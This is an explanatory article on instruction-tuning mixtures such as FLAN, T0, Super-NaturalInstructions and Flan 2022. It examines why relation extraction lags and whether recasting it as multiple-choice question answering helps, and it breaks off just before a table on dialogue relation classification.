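# Instruction-tuning mixtures and rare tasks: does recasting a rare task in a common format help?

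## Instruction tuning, unseen tasks and relation extraction

Instruction tuning is the further training of a language model on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction with its correct answer. Researchers hoped that models trained this way on tasks such as translation, summarisation and question answering would also follow instructions for tasks left out of their training, and by 2023 they largely did. Relation extraction, the task of deciding what connection a sentence states between two named things, was an exception. In *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors*, Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2023) gave four relation-extraction tests to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Google's FLAN-T5 XXL, two of the most advanced instruction-tuned models of the time. The models averaged 47.6 and 46.5 out of 100, respectively. DeBERTa-XLarge, which also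 had no training in relation extraction, averaged 50.1 with only 0.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 175 billion and 11 billion.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. A mixture is the set of tasks used in instruction tuning, together with the rate at which training samples each one. Relation extraction is rare in the public mixtures, while question answering is common in all of them. They therefore rewrote relation extraction as multiple-choice question answering, a method they named QA4RE, and the average scores of both models rose. The reason for the increase is harder to establish, and it depends on the meaning of several terms that papers use loosely.

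### Base models and held-out tasks

A base model has been trained only to predict text, not to carry out instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a base model of 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, and called the result FLAN. They then tested it zero-shot, meaning with an instruction but no solved examples in the prompt. FLAN beat the zero-shot scores of GPT-3, a larger base model, on 20 of 25 datasets. For this comparison, the researchers gave FLAN the instruction wording that had worked best for each dataset on separate development data.

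Such a result means little unless the test tasks were new to the model. Under a lenient rule, a task counts as unseen if its dataset was absent from training, even if a dozen similar datasets were present. Wei and colleagues used a stricter rule. They sorted their datasets into clusters by task type and, to test one cluster, trained a fresh model on the others. They also removed paraphrase detection from the training data when testing entailment (whether one sentence implies another), because the two tasks are so alike. A task type excluded from training in this way is called a held-out task. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, held out four task types when training their model T0, which matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets despite being about a sixteenth of its size.

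The early mixtures included little or no relation extraction, so the task was in a sense held out by accident.

### What relation extraction asks for

In relation extraction, the model is given a sentence with two marked spans, a subject and an object, and a fixed list of relations. It must name the relation that the sentence states between them, or answer that none on the list holds. *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Irene Morgan Kirkaldy, who was "born and reared in Baltimore". The correct label for her and Baltimore is city of birth. In another of the paper's examples, someone called Baldwin says that JetBlue's chief executive, Dave Barger, is unavailable. The correct answer for "Baldwin" and "chief executive" is no relation, because the title is Barger's.

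That last answer is none-of-the-above, which datasets variously label no_relation, NA or Other. It means that no relation on the list holds between the two things, though they may be connected in some other way. Two candidates in an election are rivals, for example, but if the list has no entry for rivalry, the correct answer is still none-of-the-above. A model can reach this answer only by ruling out every relation on the list.

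Some papers also use "relation extraction" for a harder task, in which the model must find the named entities as well as the relation between them. In *LLM4RE*, Swarup, Pan and colleagues (2025) call the harder task joint relation extraction and the simpler one relation classification. The experiments on recasting, which means rewriting one task's examples in the form of another, concern relation classification.

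### Dataset, task type, format and skill

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the possible prompts with this sentence, slightly shortened here: "Amanda Knox of Seattle is being cross-examined by prosecutors". The relation between Knox and Seattle is residence. There are at least three ways to prompt a model for this relation.

| Format | What accompanies the sentence | What the model must answer |
|---|---|---|
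| Label name | The two names and a list of labels: per:city_of_birth, per:city_of_death, per:cities_of_residence, no_relation | The label per:cities_of_residence, written out |
| Multiple choice | Four lettered statements: Knox was born in Seattle, died there, lives there, or has no known relation to it | The letter C |
| Entailment | A single statement, for instance that Knox lives in Seattle | Whether the sentence implies the statement |

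The label-name version is the plain prompt, which papers call "vanilla". The other two, entailment and multiple choice, need templates, which are fixed wordings with blanks that turn a label into a statement such as "[subject] lives in the city [object]". Entailment datasets usually allow three answers (implies, contradicts, neither), but here it only matters whether the text implies the statement. In the entailment version, the model must judge each statement separately, and if none scores above a set threshold, the answer is none-of-the-above. In the paper's illustration, the plain prompt wrongly produces city of birth, while the multiple-choice prompt produces the right letter.

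This example involves four separate notions. A dataset is a particular collection of sentences with their correct labels, and all three rows could come from the same one. A task type, such as relation extraction or summarisation, is a group of datasets with the same kind of input and the same kind of answer. The format is the layout of the question and answer, which is what differs between the rows. The skill is what a reader needs to answer correctly, which here is recognising that "of Seattle" refers to where someone lives, not where she was born.

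Research papers often conflate format and skill, sometimes knowingly. Webson and colleagues define a task as a general ability that a group of datasets tests, which sounds like a skill. But they concede that the categories are fuzzy (datasets of "common sense" range from school science to American cultural norms) and sort their own collection by format. Success on a held-out task may therefore involve a new format and an old skill, or the reverse.

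Confusing a task's format with the skill it requires does the most harm in question answering. *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021) points out that almost any task can be written as a question, so translation becomes "What is the translation of X into German?" It also warns against treating everything in one format as one kind of reasoning. When question answering makes up most of a training mixture, the model sees the format often but also gets a lot of practice at reading passages closely, and either could explain a later gain on relation extraction.

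*Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* (2019) argues that the format helps mainly when the question itself takes some understanding and could not be replaced by an ID number. Multiple-choice relation extraction does poorly by this standard, because the question never changes and anything that needs understanding is in the options. But the paper also accepts using the format to transfer what a model has learned from question answering to another task, and any benefit from recasting would have to come from this transfer.

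### How the scoring works

Precision (P) is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the right answers that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which stays low if either is low. In relation extraction, researchers usually compute all three over the listed relations only, so a correct "none of the above" earns no credit.

In a hypothetical set of 100 sentences, 20 state a listed relation and 80 do not. A model names a relation for 30 of the 100. It is right on 12, picks the wrong relation on 4, and names a relation where there is none on 14. It misses the remaining 4 relations. Precision is 12/30, or 40 per cent, recall is 12/20, or 60 per cent, and F1 is 48 per cent. Accuracy over all 100 sentences is 78 per cent, because it also counts the 66 on which the model correctly answered none-of-the-above.

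A program that always answers none-of-the-above has an accuracy of 80 per cent, better than the model's, but its F1 is zero because it has extracted nothing. This is why F1 excludes the negative class here. *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean language tests, explains that a score including this dominant class would reward models for concentrating on it. Harbecke, Chen and colleagues (2022) add in *Why only Micro-F1?* that F1 pooled over every class, including negatives, equals accuracy.

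None-of-the-above pairs still affect the score, because each relation a model assigns to such a pair lowers its precision. With the plain prompt on TACRED, the largest of the four benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues measured a recall of 68.8 for text-davinci-003 but a precision of 36.9, so nearly two of every three relations it named were wrong.

The pooled score, micro-F1, gives every sentence equal weight. Macro-F1 computes a score for each relation and averages them, so rare relations count as much as common ones. Harbecke and colleagues compared two systems on TACRED that were one point apart in micro-F1 but seventeen apart in macro-F1. Zhang and colleagues report micro-F1 in their main comparison.

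### The four benchmarks

- TACRED, which the 2017 paper introduced, has 106,264 sentences from news and web text and 41 relations involving people and organisations; 79.5 per cent of the answers are none-of-the-above.
- TACREV is TACRED with corrected development and test labels: Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, had trained annotators recheck the roughly 5,000 hardest examples, changed about half, and saw the average F1 of 49 existing models rise from 62.1 to 70.1.
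- Re-TACRED is a relabelling of the whole dataset by Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, who disagreed with 23.9 per cent of the old labels and kept 91,467 sentences and 40 relations.
- SemEval-2010 Task 8, a competition dataset from 2010 that Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2010 Task 8*, describe, has 10,717 sentences and nine relations between common nouns, such as cause and effect; direction counts, which makes 19 labels with none-of-the-above.

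Three-quarters of the labels that Stoica and colleagues corrected changed from none-of-the-above to a listed relation. A model scored on the original TACRED therefore sometimes loses precision for a correct answer. Stanford NLP, which created the dataset, now advises users to consider the corrected labels from TACREV.

### How large the puzzle is

The 2023 result looks less uniform across individual benchmarks than it does on average. These F1 scores are from Zhang and colleagues, with the plain prompt for the two large models and the entailment format for DeBERTa.

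| Model | TACRED | TACREV | Re-TACRED | SemEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-XLarge | 55.1 | 57.2 | 64.3 | 23.7 | 50.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 48.1 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 36.0 | 47.6 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 49.9 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 29.2 | 46.5 |

DeBERTa leads by five to nine points on the three versions of TACRED and loses clearly on SemEval. The three versions share most of their sentences, so the average in effect counts one body of text three times. The scores also come from samples of 1,000 test sentences. FLAN-T5 XXL scored 49.9 on the TACRED sample but 46.7 on the full test set, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence. The gap on the TACRED versions is probably real, but it does not show that large models in general cannot extract relations.

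The comparison between DeBERTa and the large models varied the format as well as the size of the model. DeBERTa had been trained on entailment and received each relation as a readable statement built from a hand-written template, while the large models received raw label names.

The weakness predates instruction tuning. In *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues (2022) gave the original GPT-3, a base model, solved examples from a pool of 100 and tested it on three biomedical relation datasets. It averaged 36.0, against 47.4 for the small model RoBERTa-large trained on the same 100 examples. The researchers traced part of the shortfall to the none-of-the-above category. Because the gap already existed in a base model, a thin instruction mixture can explain at most why instruction tuning failed to close it.

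The problem persisted in later models. Swarup and colleagues tested five, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, on two datasets with long lists of relations. Their average F1 was between 7 and 17, compared with 88 to 90 for small models with full training. Those figures exaggerate the gap because the large models' averages include prompts that did not list the relations. The TACRED part also counts none-of-the-above, so the numbers are not comparable with those in the table.

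### Four views of what helps

There are four competing views on what makes a model do well on a task type that its training barely covered. The first is that breadth is enough, because a model tuned on enough task types learns to follow instructions in general. Wei and colleagues concluded this when scores on held-out task clusters rose with the number of training clusters. The second is that the choice of tasks matters more than their number, because some tasks help a given target and others harm it. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) estimates these effects for every pairing of eight task types, with the target absent from training.

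Zhang and colleagues think recasting a rare task helps because the model already knows the new format. This is the alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means matching a task to a format the model knows, not fitting AI systems to human values. The remaining view is that multiple choice is simply easier to answer, whatever the model trained on, because the options are spelled out and the model only has to produce a single letter. Under both views, recasting should raise the scores of an ordinary instruction-tuned model. They differ over a model whose training contained little or no multiple choice, which should gain much less if recasting helps because the format is familiar.

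## What the FLAN, T0 and later training mixtures contain

The alignment hypothesis rests on a count of the tasks in the public mixtures, which anyone can check against the published dataset lists. But the lists alone don't show how often a model is trained on each task, because that also depends on the sampling rules. A small dataset's share of the mixture can differ more than tenfold between FLAN's rule and T0's.

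### FLAN

Wei and colleagues assembled FLAN from 62 existing datasets in 12 clusters. The largest cluster is summarisation, with 11 datasets, followed by translation with eight, entailment with seven and reading comprehension with six. Smaller ones include sentiment analysis, answering trivia questions from memory, and converting structured data into sentences. None of the clusters, including the miscellaneous one, contains a relation extraction dataset.

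The researchers wrote ten templates for each dataset by hand. Most describe the dataset's original task, but up to three reverse it. For instance, if the original task is to judge whether a film review is positive, the reversed task is to write a review.

For classification tasks, FLAN's prompts end with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers. An entailment prompt may offer "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say". FLAN therefore has the model choose from a list much more often than its question-answering datasets alone would suggest. In the examples that Wei and colleagues print, the correct output is the text of the chosen option ("dirt", for a science question about plants), whereas the multiple-choice version of relation extraction asks for a letter.

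Wei and colleagues used two limits to stop large datasets from dominating. They kept at most 30,000 training examples from each dataset, then sampled the datasets in proportion to their size, counting at most 3,000 examples for each. A dataset of 30,000 examples is therefore sampled as often as one of 3,000, and CommitmentBank, an entailment dataset with only 200 training examples, is sampled a fifteenth as often.

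### T0 and its prompt collection

Webson and colleagues also arrived at 62 datasets and 12 task types for T0, but they defined the types differently. They split question answering into three types: multiple choice, extractive (the model copies the answer from a passage) and closed-book (it answers from memory). They would have preferred to sort these datasets by content, but could not clearly separate common sense from ordinary reading comprehension.

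Thirty-six people at 24 institutions contributed templates after an open call to researchers. They were encouraged to vary the style, as long as a fluent English speaker new to the task would understand the prompt. The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets when the paper appeared, and T0 uses part of it. As in FLAN, some prompts reverse the original task, for example by asking for a document that fits a given summary.

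T0's sampling rule does much less than FLAN's to even out the datasets. Webson and colleagues pooled and shuffled all the examples, so each dataset's share is proportional to its size, except that a dataset with more than 500,000 examples counts as 500,000 divided by its number of templates. A dataset just above the threshold can therefore count for much less than one just below it. With ten templates, a dataset of 600,000 examples counts as 50,000, while one of 400,000 counts in full. Below the threshold there is no levelling, so a dataset of 100,000 examples gets a hundred times the weight of one with 1,000, compared with three times under FLAN's rule.

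T0 trained on 39 of the datasets. T0+ added ten that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3, and T0++ added six more from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, for a total of 55. None of the three versions trained on any entailment dataset. Webson and colleagues reserved entailment for testing because people can do it without having practised it.

### Super-NaturalInstructions

The next large collection, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), was nominally more than twenty times as long, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Its 88 contributors, who were researchers, practitioners and students, submitted tasks through GitHub for other contributors to review. Each task has a written definition (57 words on average, compared with eight for a FLAN instruction), and most have examples of right and wrong answers.

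A "task" here is often smaller than a dataset. Contributors could turn the intermediate steps of building a dataset into tasks, such as paraphrasing a question or rating its quality. They could also invent simple exercises, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. One source can therefore supply several tasks. MultiNLI, an entailment dataset that FLAN counts once, supplies four. The 1,616 tasks are more varied than FLAN's 62 datasets, but by less than the 26-fold difference in number.

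Wang and colleagues capped each task at 6,500 examples, so the largest tasks are only about twice the average size of 3,106. They trained their model, Tk-Instruct, on only part of the collection because they set aside 12 task types for testing, again including entailment.

### Flan 2022

FLAN-T5, one of the two model families in the QA4RE experiments, was trained on a mixture called Flan 2022. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google built it by merging FLAN, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions with additional data for dialogue, programming and step-by-step reasoning. The mixture has 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. Some prompts contain only an instruction, others add solved examples, and others ask for the reasoning before the answer.

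Super-NaturalInstructions supplies 1,556 of the 1,836 tasks (85 per cent) but has only 25 per cent of the sampling weight. The original FLAN datasets and the new dialogue and programming tasks together have 46 per cent, and P3 has 28 per cent.

To choose these weights, Longpre and colleagues trained models with one source left out at a time and ranked the sources by their effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They set the final values partly by intuition. They also varied the layout of multiple-choice examples, changing how the options and expected answers looked and sometimes leaving the options out. FLAN-T5 was thus trained on multiple-choice examples in varied layouts, with source weights tuned partly on a multiple-choice test.

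### How common each task type is

Zhang and colleagues counted relation extraction and question answering in several mixtures. The table sets their figures beside counts from the published task lists.

| Mixture | Relation extraction, 2023 count | Question answering, 2023 count | Question answering, task lists | Entailment, task lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (62 datasets) | 0% | 21% | 13 datasets (21%) | 7 datasets (11.3%) |
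| T0 (62 datasets) | 0% | 27.4% | 33 datasets (53%) | 3 datasets, none used in training |
| Super-NaturalInstructions (1,616 tasks) | under 0.5% | over 12% | 207 tasks (12.8%) | 27 tasks (1.7%) |

Zhang and colleagues also examined MetaICL, a collection of 142 tasks used to train models on solved examples without instructions. They found that 28.9 per cent of it was question answering and none was relation extraction. The figure of 207 tasks for Super-NaturalInstructions comes from *ADAPT* (Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh, 2025), which tabulates twenty of that collection's larger task types.

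The FLAN figure is correct. It covers 13 datasets: eight for reading comprehension (two of which also require common sense), three for answering questions from memory and two for answering questions within a conversation. The boundary is debatable because FLAN has four other datasets, for commonsense reasoning, whose prompts also list possible answers. Including them would raise the share to 27 per cent.

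The 2023 count for T0 is much too low if it means question answering in general. A share of 27.4 per cent of 62 datasets is 17 datasets, the number that Webson and colleagues list as multiple choice. Adding the ten extractive and six closed-book datasets brings the total to 33, more than half the collection. Some of these were used only for T0+ and T0++, but the proportion barely changes without them. Of the 39 datasets that T0 itself trained on, 21 are question answering, and 11 of those are multiple choice.

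Zhang and colleagues probably overstate the share of multiple-choice question answering in Super-NaturalInstructions. They put it at 12 to 15 per cent, there and in the data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, but 12.8 per cent is the share for question answering of every kind. They also call question answering the most popular format in all the collections. Counted by task, that is not true of Super-NaturalInstructions, which has 394 translation tasks, nearly twice as many as for question answering.

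The main contrast holds after these corrections. Even in Super-NaturalInstructions, question answering has at least 25 times as many tasks as relation extraction. The corrections matter more for comparisons between mixtures. When all three are counted the same way, question answering makes up 53 per cent of T0's collection, 21 per cent of FLAN and 13 per cent of Super-NaturalInstructions, a much wider spread than in the 2023 figures.

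The zeros for relation extraction count only datasets with that name, so the mixtures may still train the skill. For example, a question about where someone was born is question answering, but it requires the reader to recognise a relation that TACRED also lists. Webson and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with the tasks they held out, noting that question-answering datasets may contain what amount to entailment or pronoun-resolution questions and that inspecting every dataset for them would be impractical.

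Reversed templates could also give FLAN some relation extraction that a count of datasets would miss. In four FLAN datasets, the model turns structured data into sentences. A reversed version would have the model recover the data from a sentence, which is close to relation extraction.

The table includes entailment because it is the other format researchers use to recast relation extraction. About a ninth of FLAN's datasets are for entailment, while T0 was trained on none. If recasting works because the model was trained on the new format, an entailment prompt should help a model trained on FLAN considerably more than it helps T0.

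### Why the share depends on what is counted

All the percentages so far count each dataset or task once, regardless of its size. To see how much this matters, suppose a mixture has three question-answering datasets, with 100,000, 5,000 and 3,000 examples, and one relation-extraction dataset with 500.

| What is counted | Question answering | Relation extraction | Relation-extraction share |
|---|---|---|---|
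| Datasets | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Examples | 108,000 | 500 | 0.46% |
| Examples after FLAN's limit of 30,000 per dataset | 38,000 | 500 | 1.3% |
| FLAN's sampling weights | 9,000 | 500 | 5.3% |

The last row gives the share of training examples that would be relation examples under FLAN's method, about one in 19. Under T0's rule the share would be 0.46 per cent, or one in 217, because no dataset here reaches the threshold of 500,000.

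FLAN's limit of 30,000 examples per dataset does not change the last row, because the largest dataset has a weight of 3,000 with or without it. The limit only affects how many different examples the model can be trained on. Under the cap on the weights, each example in a large dataset is drawn less often. An example from the dataset trimmed to 30,000 is drawn a tenth as often as one from either of the two smallest datasets.

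The same arithmetic applies to FLAN-T5. Zhang and colleagues put tasks resembling relation extraction at under 0.5 per cent of its 1,836 training tasks, or at most nine. FLAN and T0 had no such datasets, so these tasks probably came from Super-NaturalInstructions, which has 25 per cent of the sampling weight. If they were sampled as often as the average task from that source, they made up at most 9/1,556 × 25 per cent, or about 0.14 per cent, of training examples. Relation extraction was therefore probably rarer in FLAN-T5's training than the published figure suggests, which makes these models a better test of the hypothesis.

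Length matters as well. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a question with its passage takes up far more of them than a pair of short sentences. The table that Kadasi and colleagues give for their twenty task types allows a direct comparison:

| Task type | Share of tasks | Share of examples | Share of tokens | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 16.8% | 11.8% | 23.2% | 226 |
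| Translation | 32.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 61 |
| Information extraction | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.5% | 73 |
| Entailment | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 53 |

The percentages are higher than those for the whole collection because they cover only these twenty types. Translation has the most tasks and examples, but question answering has the most tokens. Information extraction, the type in this table closest to relation extraction, has about a sixth as many tasks as question answering and about a sixteenth as many tokens.

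The number of examples a model sees is probably a better guide to its familiarity with a format than the number of tokens, because each question shows the layout of question and answer only once, however long the passage is. The number of tokens may be the better guide to skill at close reading, since long passages give the model more reading practice.

### Later mixtures and closed models

The tasks in public mixtures soon became harder to count. Meta counted 2,207 tasks in OPT-IML, which it developed at about the same time as Flan 2022. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 2,067 of them also appear in Flan 2022. That exceeds Flan 2022's total of 1,836 tasks because Meta counted a task again when it occurred in more than one source collection.

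Flan 2022 and OPT-IML also weight similar material differently. The original FLAN collection gets 46 per cent of the weight in Flan 2022 and 20 per cent in OPT-IML, while P3 gets 28 per cent in Flan 2022 and 45 per cent in OPT-IML. Although OPT-IML's sources are public, Longpre and colleagues note that Meta did not release the assembled collection, including its templates and mixing of examples. Outsiders therefore cannot reconstruct exactly the data its models were trained on.

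Task shares are also hard to measure in data written by language models. Self-Instruct, from December 2022, has 82,000 examples that GPT-3 generated, and Longpre and colleagues list its number of tasks as unknown. Because it wasn't assembled from named datasets, someone would have to label the examples to find what share of them are relation extraction.

Researchers still use the older collections to study mixtures. In late 2025, Kadasi and colleagues trained small models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on their twenty task types from Super-NaturalInstructions. They compared three sampling rules. With uniform sampling, every type receives 5 per cent of the training tokens, so information extraction gets as much as question answering. With sampling in proportion to size, question answering gets about five times as much.

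Their third rule, ADAPT, learns the proportions during training. After each trial update, it measures the model's error on separate examples of each type and adjusts the mixture to reduce the largest errors. An extra term in the objective discourages it from concentrating on a single type. A rule like this can give a task type that is scarce in the data a large share of the training, and the final proportions are unknown until training ends.

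For closed models, there is no published task list to start from. Wang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's training data covered 14,378 instructions in ten broad task types, and that OpenAI had not made the data public. These types are too coarse to show how much relation extraction the data contained. Zhang and colleagues estimate the share of question answering in this data but give no figure for relation extraction. Four of the six models in their main comparison, including text-davinci-003, came from OpenAI. It is plausible to assume that relation extraction was rare in the training data for those four, but only the two FLAN-T5 models have a published list to support this.

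These lists also leave out what a base model was trained on before instruction tuning. Webson and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which amounts to direct training in question answering. They suspect that such material contributes a lot to what base models can do without examples. A model may therefore have learned the question-and-answer format well before instruction tuning, so a count of the mixture's tasks covers only the later part of its exposure.

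## The view that a wide range of training tasks is enough

If training on enough kinds of task teaches a model to follow instructions in general, the near-absence of relation extraction from the public mixtures should hardly matter. Pretraining on biographies and company reports already gives a base model enough information about relations such as living in a city or running a firm. The base model does not reliably treat a prompt as a request, but training on translation, summarisation and dozens of other tasks could teach it to do so. The model should then be able to perform relation extraction given only a description of the task and a list of permitted labels.

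If this view is right, removing the instructions from training should hurt performance, and scores on held-out tasks should rise as the mixture grows. Scores should also improve on task types unlike any in the mixture, which is what matters for relation extraction. The evidence is good on instructions, fairly good on mixture size, and weak on unrelated task types.

### Whether the instructions matter

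A model might improve because it has practised many tasks, whatever the instructions say. To test this, Wei and colleagues tuned two more versions of FLAN's base model. They trained one on inputs and outputs without instructions, such as "The dog runs." and its French translation. For the other, they put only the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both versions did substantially worse than FLAN on four held-out task clusters.

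Wang and colleagues found the same with Super-NaturalInstructions. They scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. When the prompts for held-out tasks gave a written definition, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with short task names scored 33.3. The same model trained with definitions scored 45.0.

But their models did not learn to follow instructions in every form. After training on prompts with two solved examples and no definition, the model scored 49.3 on held-out tasks in the same format, but only 22.4 when given just a definition. Training with both a definition and examples made it far more reliable, with scores of 42.1 given a definition alone and 49.0 given examples alone.

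T0 had a similar problem. Wang and colleagues tested it on 119 held-out English tasks, each with a long definition and two solved examples. It scored 32.3, barely above its base model's 30.2, while their Tk-Instruct, which has the same number of parameters, scored 62.0. They suspect that their prompts looked too different from the ones T0 had trained on. T0's training covered many task types, yet its ability to follow instructions did not carry over to an unfamiliar style of prompt. This counts against the view that breadth is enough and fits the alignment hypothesis fairly well.

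### Gains on held-out task types

The strongest evidence for breadth comes from entailment. Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on entailment after training it without any entailment or paraphrase data. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reprints FLAN's scores beside those of its base model. Accuracy rose from 35.7 to 51.1 per cent on MNLI, where guessing among three answers would give about 33 per cent, and from 42.9 to 64.1 per cent on the smaller CommitmentBank. FLAN without examples in the prompt also beat GPT-3 with examples on ten datasets, though again with the best wording for each dataset.

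Webson and colleagues made a stricter comparison for T0, taking the median score over all their prompts for a dataset rather than choosing the best wording. T0 beat its own base model on all 11 held-out datasets and matched or beat GPT-3 on nine. They also tried it on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a community collection of unusual tests, such as working out the order of a row of objects or telling true statements from popular misconceptions. The T0 models did better than a large baseline language model on 13. Nothing in the training mixture targeted these skills, so the result is hard to explain without some general ability to follow instructions.

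The benefit of training on many tasks may depend on model size. Wei and colleagues tested five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning helped the two largest models on held-out tasks but hurt the three with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They suggest that learning about 40 tasks uses up a small model's capacity. Webson and colleagues, however, saw gains at 3 billion parameters, and point to their base model's different design and pretraining and to their more varied prompts. Wang and colleagues also found that models from the same family as T0 improved steadily with size. The harm to small models therefore probably came from FLAN's set-up and is not evidence against breadth in general.

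### How scores change with the number of tasks

Wei and colleagues also measured the effect of breadth directly. They held out entailment, commonsense reasoning and questions answered from memory, then trained on one to seven of the remaining clusters, starting with those that had the most datasets. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, which contributed very little, and was still rising at seven. Because they added the clusters in a fixed order, each step changed both how many tasks the model trained on and which ones. The pairwise estimates in *A helps B while B hurts A* are meant to address this difficulty.

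Webson and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55. The median score rose both times on all five datasets they could still use for testing. All five tested entailment, because T0++, the model trained on 55 datasets, had trained on every other task type. The experiment therefore didn't measure the effect on other held-out types. More varied prompts for the same datasets also helped. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median on 8 of 11 held-out datasets, and adding the reversed prompts raised it on 9.

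Wang and colleagues used Super-NaturalInstructions to train models on up to 757 tasks. Performance grew log-linearly with the number of tasks, meaning that each doubling added about the same number of points. Adding more examples of each task stopped helping at 64 per task. More tasks could also make up for a smaller model, as one trained on all 757 scored 48.0, about the same as the next size up trained on 128 (48.4). These tests mostly used two solved examples in the prompt, so they are not zero-shot, but they suggest that adding tasks helps more than adding examples of each task.

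Longpre and colleagues trained five sizes of T5, the base model behind FLAN-T5, on random subsets of the Flan 2022 collection, ranging from 8 to about 1,800 tasks. Scores on tasks that were always in the training data peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, kept rising log-linearly up to the full mixture for every size except the smallest.

However, MMLU is a poor proxy for a rare task type. Its questions were absent from the training data, but every run included eight fixed tasks, four of which were question answering. MMLU would not count as unseen under Wei and colleagues' rule, and Iyer and colleagues class it as a new dataset from a familiar category. The rising curve mainly shows that a broad mixture helps with new questions in a well-practised format.

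Longpre and colleagues themselves warn against treating all tasks as equal, and their other results show why. They tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model on different collections and tested it zero-shot on MMLU:

| Training collection | Approximate size | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,600 tasks | 35.6 |
| FLAN | 62 datasets | 41.4 |
| P3 | 180 datasets | 46.1 |
| Flan 2022 | 1,800 tasks | 50.3 |

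Super-NaturalInstructions, the collection with 1,600 tasks, came last, well behind FLAN's 62 datasets. The researchers also gave all sources equal weight and left out one at a time. Removing Super-NaturalInstructions took away most of the tasks but lowered the MMLU score by only half a point, from 47.3 to 46.8, while removing the FLAN datasets lowered it by 1.6 points. Reversed tasks had a large effect even though they added little novelty. Without them, the full Flan 2022 recipe fell from 50.3 to 41.7.

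### Why the average can rise while a rare type stays poor

Iyer and colleagues ran the most useful experiment for this question, because they report each held-out task type separately. They tuned the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, Meta's base model, on nested sets of 16 to 1,531 tasks. Across all their tests, which include both held-out and familiar task types, the average zero-shot score rose from 28.7 at 16 tasks to 44.5 at 1,024, then leveled off at 44.7. The table shows only the four held-out types. The scores are mostly ROUGE-L, and the last column is a simple average of the other four.

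| Training tasks | Cause and effect | Grammar correction | Stereotype detection | Word analogy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1 | 70.5 | 41.6 | 8.3 | 34.4 |
| 64 | 21.2 | 81.5 | 43.9 | 13.5 | 40.0 |
| 256 | 51.2 | 82.6 | 41.5 | 9.1 | 46.1 |
| 1,024 | 55.3 | 87.5 | 54.8 | 16.2 | 53.5 |
| 1,531 | 62.1 | 85.4 | 56.8 | 13.5 | 54.5 |

The average in the last column rises by 20 points, but more than half of that comes from cause and effect, which gained 45 points. Word analogy (completing a pair of words by analogy with another pair) moves between 8 and 16 with no clear trend after the first step. The rise in the average therefore doesn't mean that every new task type, word analogy included, benefits from more training tasks.

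Judging by the curve, adding still more tasks is unlikely to fix this either. Up to 1,024 tasks, the average in the last column rose about three points per doubling. Even if that rate continued, another ten points would take roughly 12,000 tasks, and a task type that behaves like word analogy would gain almost nothing.

In a second experiment, Iyer and colleagues increased the number of task categories from 4 to 93, adding the largest first. The four largest already contained 673 tasks, so this is closer to a test of variety alone. The overall zero-shot average rose from 42.2 to 44.7, but word analogy fell from 32.5 with 4 categories to 11.4 with 16, and stayed near 13 after that. Each score is based on at most 250 examples per task, but this 21-point fall is much larger than the 8-point range in word analogy scores (about 9 to 17) when the researchers changed only the cap on large datasets.

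With five solved examples in the prompt, the model trained on 1,531 tasks scored 55.9 on word analogy, four times its zero-shot score. It evidently had much of the skill but did not produce the right kind of answer from the instruction alone. Word analogy scores also dropped after Iyer and colleagues added dialogue data to the mixture, and they traced that drop to answers that broke the required format. If relation extraction fails for similar reasons, changing the format could help more than adding tasks to the mixture, although this evidence comes from only one task type.

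Some held-out task types also resemble tasks in the mixture. A model never trained on entailment has still practised reading a passage and judging whether an answer agrees with it. The standard tests favour such types because researchers tend to choose well-known tasks with several public datasets. FLAN's tests, for instance, covered translation, question answering and entailment, but not relation extraction. The published averages therefore cover tasks that are more central to language research than the ones that mixtures leave out.

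### Relation classification in dialogue

One study of breadth, *InstructDial* (Gupta, Jiao and colleagues, 2022), did hold out a relation task. It collected 48 dialogue tasks from 59 datasets and used them to tune two models that had already trained on a general mixture like T0's. It kept six tasks for testing, including one in which the model had to name the relation between two people in a conversation, and removed every relation-based task from training. The scores below are the accuracy of the smaller model (406 million parameters) on the four test tasks that involve classification or selection.

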